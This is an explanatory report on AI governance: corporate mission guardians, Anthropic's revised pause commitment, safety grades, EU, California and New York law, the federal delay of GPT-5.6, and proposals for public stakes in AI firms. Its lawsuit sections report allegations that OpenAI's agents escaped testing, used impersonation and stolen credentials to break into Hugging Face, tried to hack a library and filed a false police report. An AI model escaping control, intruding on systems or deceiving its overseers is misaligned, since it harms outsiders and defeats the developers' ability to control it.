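AI companies have kept some costly commitments and rewritten others before having to act on them. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar promises.

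### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, count only three companies that have taken investors' money and let self-appointed guardians overrule those investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit. The three are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, where this arrangement was tested longest. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000.

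To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an eleven-member board. Nine seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the independent directors looked after the social mission and the brand. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont in 2008 because the directors objected.

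In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Its directors objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Zinger could not stop selling there while continuing elsewhere in the country. Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, had opposed the decision but took much of the blame. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued.

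Unilever's shares soon lost almost $10 billion in value, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Unilever also published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, so we can't tell from either figure how much of the loss was due to the guardians.

In June 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and settled with Zinger, giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to drop him as a licensee had ended with him owning the rights. The directors sued, and in a settlement Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers.

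The dispute resumed after Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

### Should investors be able to remove a guardian?

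Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, business partners and employees with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them, and bonuses can't reward them for benefiting humanity because nobody can measure that well enough. In the worst case, guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and count OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as an example.

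Fried and Reiter prefer a guardian that a large majority of shareholders can remove, as Anthropic's could under its original arrangement. A guardian that fears removal can still push the company towards its mission but has reason to avoid anything most shareholders would find outrageous. Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders would use this power if humanity were really in danger. Even those who wanted to might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

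Three companies are little evidence for a general rule, particularly as Anthropic's guardian has not yet faced a public crisis. The Ben & Jerry's case is also a poor match for an AI safety dispute. Fried and Reiter argue that its directors went outside the company's historical mission by taking a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, whereas a guardian that stopped a dangerous model would be doing its job. Altman's dismissal may not have been about safety either. Fried discloses in the paper that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.

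A guardian that shareholders can remove may fail to restrain a company just when the public needs it to. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to outsiders. A delay would remove the danger but cost the company $50 billion. Society should want the delay, which avoids $100 billion of expected damage. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss from the danger is at most $20 billion. That is less than the cost of the delay, so they would do better to remove the guardian and release the model. Investors who also owned shares in the rest of the economy would bear some of the outside damage, which might make them more cautious.

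Fried and Reiter accept that a removable guardian is more likely to do too little, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. Their argument for making guardians removable is strongest as advice to investors. At Anthropic, outside investors can no longer remove the trust without the founders' support, so the argument there is also one for trusting the founders.

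### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The policy set safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording that PC Gamer quoted.

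Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was firm. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

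Anthropic did meet some of the policy's requirements. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it has since improved them. It also reported its own lapses in a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), admitting in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. That explanation may well be true, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a rule it wrote for itself.

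On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with narrower ones. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it commits to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
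- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning roughly that the model could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

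Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to finish models of this kind at the same time, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in this case, because it has no lead and its competitors are not all careful. Yet this is when outsiders would most want somebody to slow down. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

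### Why Anthropic changed the policy

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was uncertainty about when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Another reason was that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

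The third reason was that Anthropic might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

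Williams and Freund add that the old policy rewarded Anthropic for playing down danger, because admitting that a model had passed a threshold might have forced the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. Such an admission now has smaller consequences, so the company has less reason to avoid it. This is a good argument against relying on a company to judge whether its own models have passed a threshold, but an outside assessor could have solved the problem without Anthropic giving up the promise.

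Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and accepted some new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, although the goals are not binding. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. The trust also receives regular briefings, which should make it less likely to miss a danger. But it could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the promise, because under version 3.0 of the policy, the board approves changes and only has to consult the trust.

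### The criticism

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit what it would not do than to keep a promise it would probably break. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that reports a high risk and carries on. They said Anthropic could have made less demanding promises without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

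Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who believed that Anthropic had broken its word, and some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic changed its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, rather than breaking it in a crisis, but the difference may not matter much to someone who had relied on the promise.

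In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led a public attack on the company. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) challenged what it called a disconnect between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They included Oliver Hart, the economist who developed the theory of incomplete contracts, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

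The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length. The more serious charge is that Anthropic warns about a dangerous race while trying to win it. The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether that charge is right, and some signatories run their own AI companies.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators such as testing for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The institute averaged their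 grades on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

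"Existential safety" covers the companies' plans and research for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. From the winter 2025 edition to the next, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's rose from D to D+.

These grades measure how good the companies' practices are, not whether they keep their promises, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing would get an F without breaking its word. The experts also chose for themselves how much each indicator counted, so a small gap between two companies means little. Mistral, which publishes its model weights, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalised open-source developers because their customers can add safety controls.

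The index provides more direct evidence where it tracks changes to companies' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. All four had also gradually reversed bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Because the four companies with the highest grades all backed away from the same commitments, bad faith at one company is unlikely to fully explain the changes.

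The best example of a company losing business to keep a commitment also comes from military work. Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The limits it kept were narrower than they might sound. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A company will struggle to enforce any limit on its model's use if it cannot find out what customers do with it.

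### The cost of keeping a promise alone

Anthropic defends the new policy mainly by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up.

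A simple game shows when promises to pause can help. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Each developer then does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer a joint pause. Neither can credibly promise to pause if the other does, because it would gain 4 instead of 3 by breaking the promise. Now suppose that carrying on alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner also fears an accident. Each developer would then pause if it were confident that the other would. Conditional promises could therefore work if each developer could check what the other was doing.

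Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing AI development but, as the Future of Life Institute points out, only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the three has defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and until somebody settles those questions, the companies give up nothing by making these offers.

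Another weakness of the competitive argument is that every leading developer can say it must keep going because a less careful rival would take its place, and if they all believe this, nobody stops. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). This is one insider's account. A unilateral pause might also achieve more than Anthropic acknowledges. Williams and Freund argue that it would be a credible signal of serious danger, since the company would be giving up money, and that it might have pushed others to act.

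If Anthropic is right that companies cannot solve this problem individually, the obvious remedy is binding rules for all of them. Anthropic agrees that having third parties govern all the relevant developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations for the industry into practice. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has campaigned less for stronger regulation than this reasoning warrants.

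### From voluntary practice to law

Voluntary commitments can be useful even if companies later weaken them, because legislators can copy them. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. By March 2026 eleven other companies had done so. According to Williams and Freund, these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic had been doing voluntarily since 2023. Because companies had already written such documents, legislators did not have to invent the idea or show that it was feasible.

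It is much easier to legally require a developer to publish a safety framework than to keep a promise to pause. Anthropic now meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, while its promise to pause was in its voluntary policy. A law can require a developer to publish its safety plan and still leave it free to drop the most expensive part.

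## What can regulation require of AI developers?

Regulation can require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, test and report on the model while it is in use, and pay for any harm it causes. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require testing and reporting. No US statute requires a developer to get approval before release, but in June 2026 the White House got OpenAI to withhold a model from the public for about two weeks.

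### Before release, during use and after harm

Approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In early 2026 some Trump administration officials described their plans as an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Approval suits harms nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. But it delays the model's benefits, and it does nothing about accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

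Testing and disclosure duties can cover development too. A law can require a developer to evaluate its models, protect their weights, report accidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Regulators then learn about dangers, and investors, journalists and mission guardians may too. But a disclosure law doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after publishing alarming test results.

Liability lets victims or public officials sue after harm occurs, so the state does not have to decide in advance which precautions are worth taking. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well where companies understand their risks better than officials do, and that it is cheap to run because courts act only when something goes wrong. It works badly where a company could not pay for the worst harm it might do, or where victims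 would probably never sue. AI developers know more about their models than any regulator, but a bad enough accident could cost more than the developer is worth, and the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. Shavell concluded that it is often best to combine liability with regulation.

| Tool | Preventing harm | Sharing the money | Wide access | Preventing concentrated power |
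|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Strong, if tests can detect the danger | None | Usually reduces it | Checks companies but gives officials more power |
| Testing and disclosure | Moderate | None | Little effect | Helps outsiders see what companies are doing |
| Liability after harm | Strong, up to what the company can pay | Compensates victims only | May make developers more cautious about whom they serve | Little effect |

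These tools do little to share AI's profits. Damages go to victims and fines to the treasury, and a company that behaves well pays neither. To give the public some of an AI company's ordinary profits, the state usually has to tax them or own shares in the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded "JUST. TAX. THEM." to talk of a government stake in OpenAI.

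Safety rules can also help the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and testers needed to comply. California and New York try to avoid this by exempting developers with smaller revenues from the main duties in their laws.

### The statutes in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties and the largest fines. It requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test the models, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

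These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can therefore stop a release after it has started, but the Act does not require approval beforehand. The Act also generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so it could be hard to apply to an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

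California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

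New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the fines by 90 percent, removed the ban and made the law similar to California's.

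| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
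| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far smaller than a European fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be for a large developer. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and the European fine would be about $2 billion. A developer that commits many violations could owe California much more than $1 million, and publicity may worry a company more than the fine does. But the state's maximum is small compared with what a company might gain by releasing a model a month early.

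The federal government has no comparable safety statute and has tried to limit the states' laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. When a similar proposal came up that autumn, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed it in a letter to Congress (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to override the laws or the courts to strike them down. By June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, members of both parties had circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

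### The delay of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).

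The government had no licensing law to rely on. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that Trump's order of 2 June had given agencies until 1 August to design a framework for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. In June that framework did not yet exist. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to be covered. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says the order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

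OpenAI nevertheless had good reason to agree. The Commerce Department had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic had disabled them worldwide for most of June. The ban was binding, unlike the request to OpenAI, and was the first US export control applied to an AI model rather than to hardware. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without prior approval (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*).

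The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had cited a source who said the administration gave it a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

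A government can therefore delay a model within days without owning any of the developer. It is much harder to say whether the delay made anyone safer, because neither side published what CAISI found or what OpenAI changed as a result. An informal request also leaves a company with no order to challenge in court, and its rivals learn little about what officials will want from them. A licensing statute could reduce both problems by setting criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

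David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy for winning a global AI race. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His objection is more persuasive against open-ended reviews than against a two-week delay. But a company cannot plan for even a short delay unless it knows when the review will end.

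### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.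 He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Bonta relies on two broad state laws. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, summarises the claims:

- Under the Unfair Competition Law, OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, developed powerful models without adequate safeguards, and is responsible for agents that used impersonation and stolen credentials to enter other companies' systems.
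- Under the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with many people's rights or property, the break-ins obstructed the use of property and OpenAI's practices endanger Californians with internet-connected devices.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the main claims. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The older laws are vaguer, so they can cover an accident the legislature did not foresee, but OpenAI can argue that nobody told it what they required.

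Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its unfair practices, fix the nuisance, repay money it gained unfairly, give up the resulting profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation, and a million misled users would make the penalty $2.5 billion for one defendant alone. An order to isolate test systems properly might matter more than either penalty, though a judge would have to decide what "properly" means.

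OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

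Other states have mostly sued on behalf of ChatGPT's users. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit also names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 14 October. Many of these make claims similar to those Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In California's case, by contrast, the main victims are outsiders who may never have used an OpenAI product.

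Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits asked the same court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. Their lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes agents that tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. The nonprofits want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, so the companies will probably challenge their standing first.

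### Licensing private regulators

Governments could also license private bodies to do the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show they knew how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would push the regulators to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

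Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that met the standards of a government-licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write a virus, the victims could not sue the developer. Victims could still sue over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved no customer. If the government revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose its protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers.

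California's SB 813 proposed a similar scheme. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, and it did not pass that year. The attorney general would have designated the private bodies and could have revoked a designation, for example if a body lost its independence from the AI industry. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage.

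Under all these proposals, developers would normally pay the body that judges them, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that refused a top rating risked losing the customer to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006. AI developers could also shop for a lenient certifier, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a certifier that lost one might lose much of its income.

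An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how researchers and the state's regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could likewise collect a fee from every AI developer and assign the certifiers itself, though it would give up much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

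But the researchers in Gujarat could measure the smoke again, whereas nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A lax certifier and a strict one might therefore have identical records for years. The government could test certifiers by giving each a model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing which found it. It would still need experts to build these tests, so private regulators would reduce its need for expertise but not remove it. The government might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified half the industry.

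### Expertise, capture, speed and borders

A public regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates and pays its experts less. CAISI tests models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements (Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026)), and it relied on OpenAI's own staff to answer questions about GPT-5.6. Such help is sensible as long as the regulator can check what it is told. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in 2019. Regulators can protect themselves better by hiring outside testers, demanding the raw results and requiring the developer to prove its case, so that a release is delayed, not approved, when they know too little to judge it.

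Even a knowledgeable regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because companies track every detail of a rule that most of the public ignores. Trump's executive order looks like an example. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch him sign a draft, then postponed the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observed that an order that already disclaimed any mandatory authority could not survive "a few last-minute calls". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the industry feared a long review would delay its products, and that opposition had been attributed to Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and Sacks.

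OpenAI reportedly supported the draft, though, so the industry was not united. A developer can benefit from a rule that slows down a rival, so legislators should be as wary of developers' support as of their opposition. The states provide some protection against this influence, since a company that persuades the White House must still persuade the attorneys general of California and New York, who answer to different voters. This is also an argument against letting Congress override state laws without replacing them with an equally strong federal law. Developers reply that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but New York copied much of California's law, which shows that states can keep the differences small.

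Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until more than five years later. Courts can be slower. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, and the remaining companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A commenter on Vinyas's post doubted that Bonta's lawsuit would have any effect in time unless he sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial. Legislatures can save time by setting duties in the statute and leaving the technical details to a regulator, as the EU did with a code of practice that it can update. Officials moved fast to delay GPT-5.6, but they did so by skipping the procedures that protect companies from arbitrary decisions.

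AI models also cross borders more easily than the laws that govern them. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and few large developers would want to give up customers in 27 countries. Losing access to that market is a weaker threat to a developer with no European sales, and it does almost nothing to control copies of a model whose weights are already public. A regulator can forbid local companies to offer such a model, but a criminal can still run it on a private computer.

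A state that does have power over a developer may make rules that protect its own people at others' expense. The export controls on Anthropic's models were a safety measure that denied access to everyone who was not American. In July 2026, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set common standards for AI. Countries could use it to agree on tests and recognise one another's results, but each would still have to write the standards into its own law and enforce them.

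## How much would the public gain from a government stake in AI companies?

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a 5% stake in the company would be worth a one-time sum of about $125 per American. Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of every large AI company could pay each American about $1,000 a year, but only if the public fund could turn its shares into cash. By early December 2026, no AI company had publicly agreed to give the government shares, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill.

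### Four proposals

OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". OpenAI wanted policymakers and AI companies to work out the funding together. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* criticised this as a voluntary arrangement.

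In July, according to Tom's Hardware, Altman wanted every leading US developer to give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. Axios reported that the shares might instead go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that Congress created for children in 2025.

Sanders introduced his Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to give the Treasury enough new shares to own half the company, and would receive nothing in return. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100, and each existing share would lose about half its value. The Treasury would get half of every share class, so a company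 could not hand over only non-voting shares. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the public equal representation on each company's board. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but could not pass one alone.

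In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) made a milder proposal to build on Trump Accounts. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and Fortune (2025) reported that the children can spend the money at 18 on education, a home or a business. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) explains that the accounts can hold only broad US index funds. Anthropic would extend them to young workers and people in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults, and would allow shares in AI companies to help fund them. It did not specify how many shares, or whether companies would have to give them.

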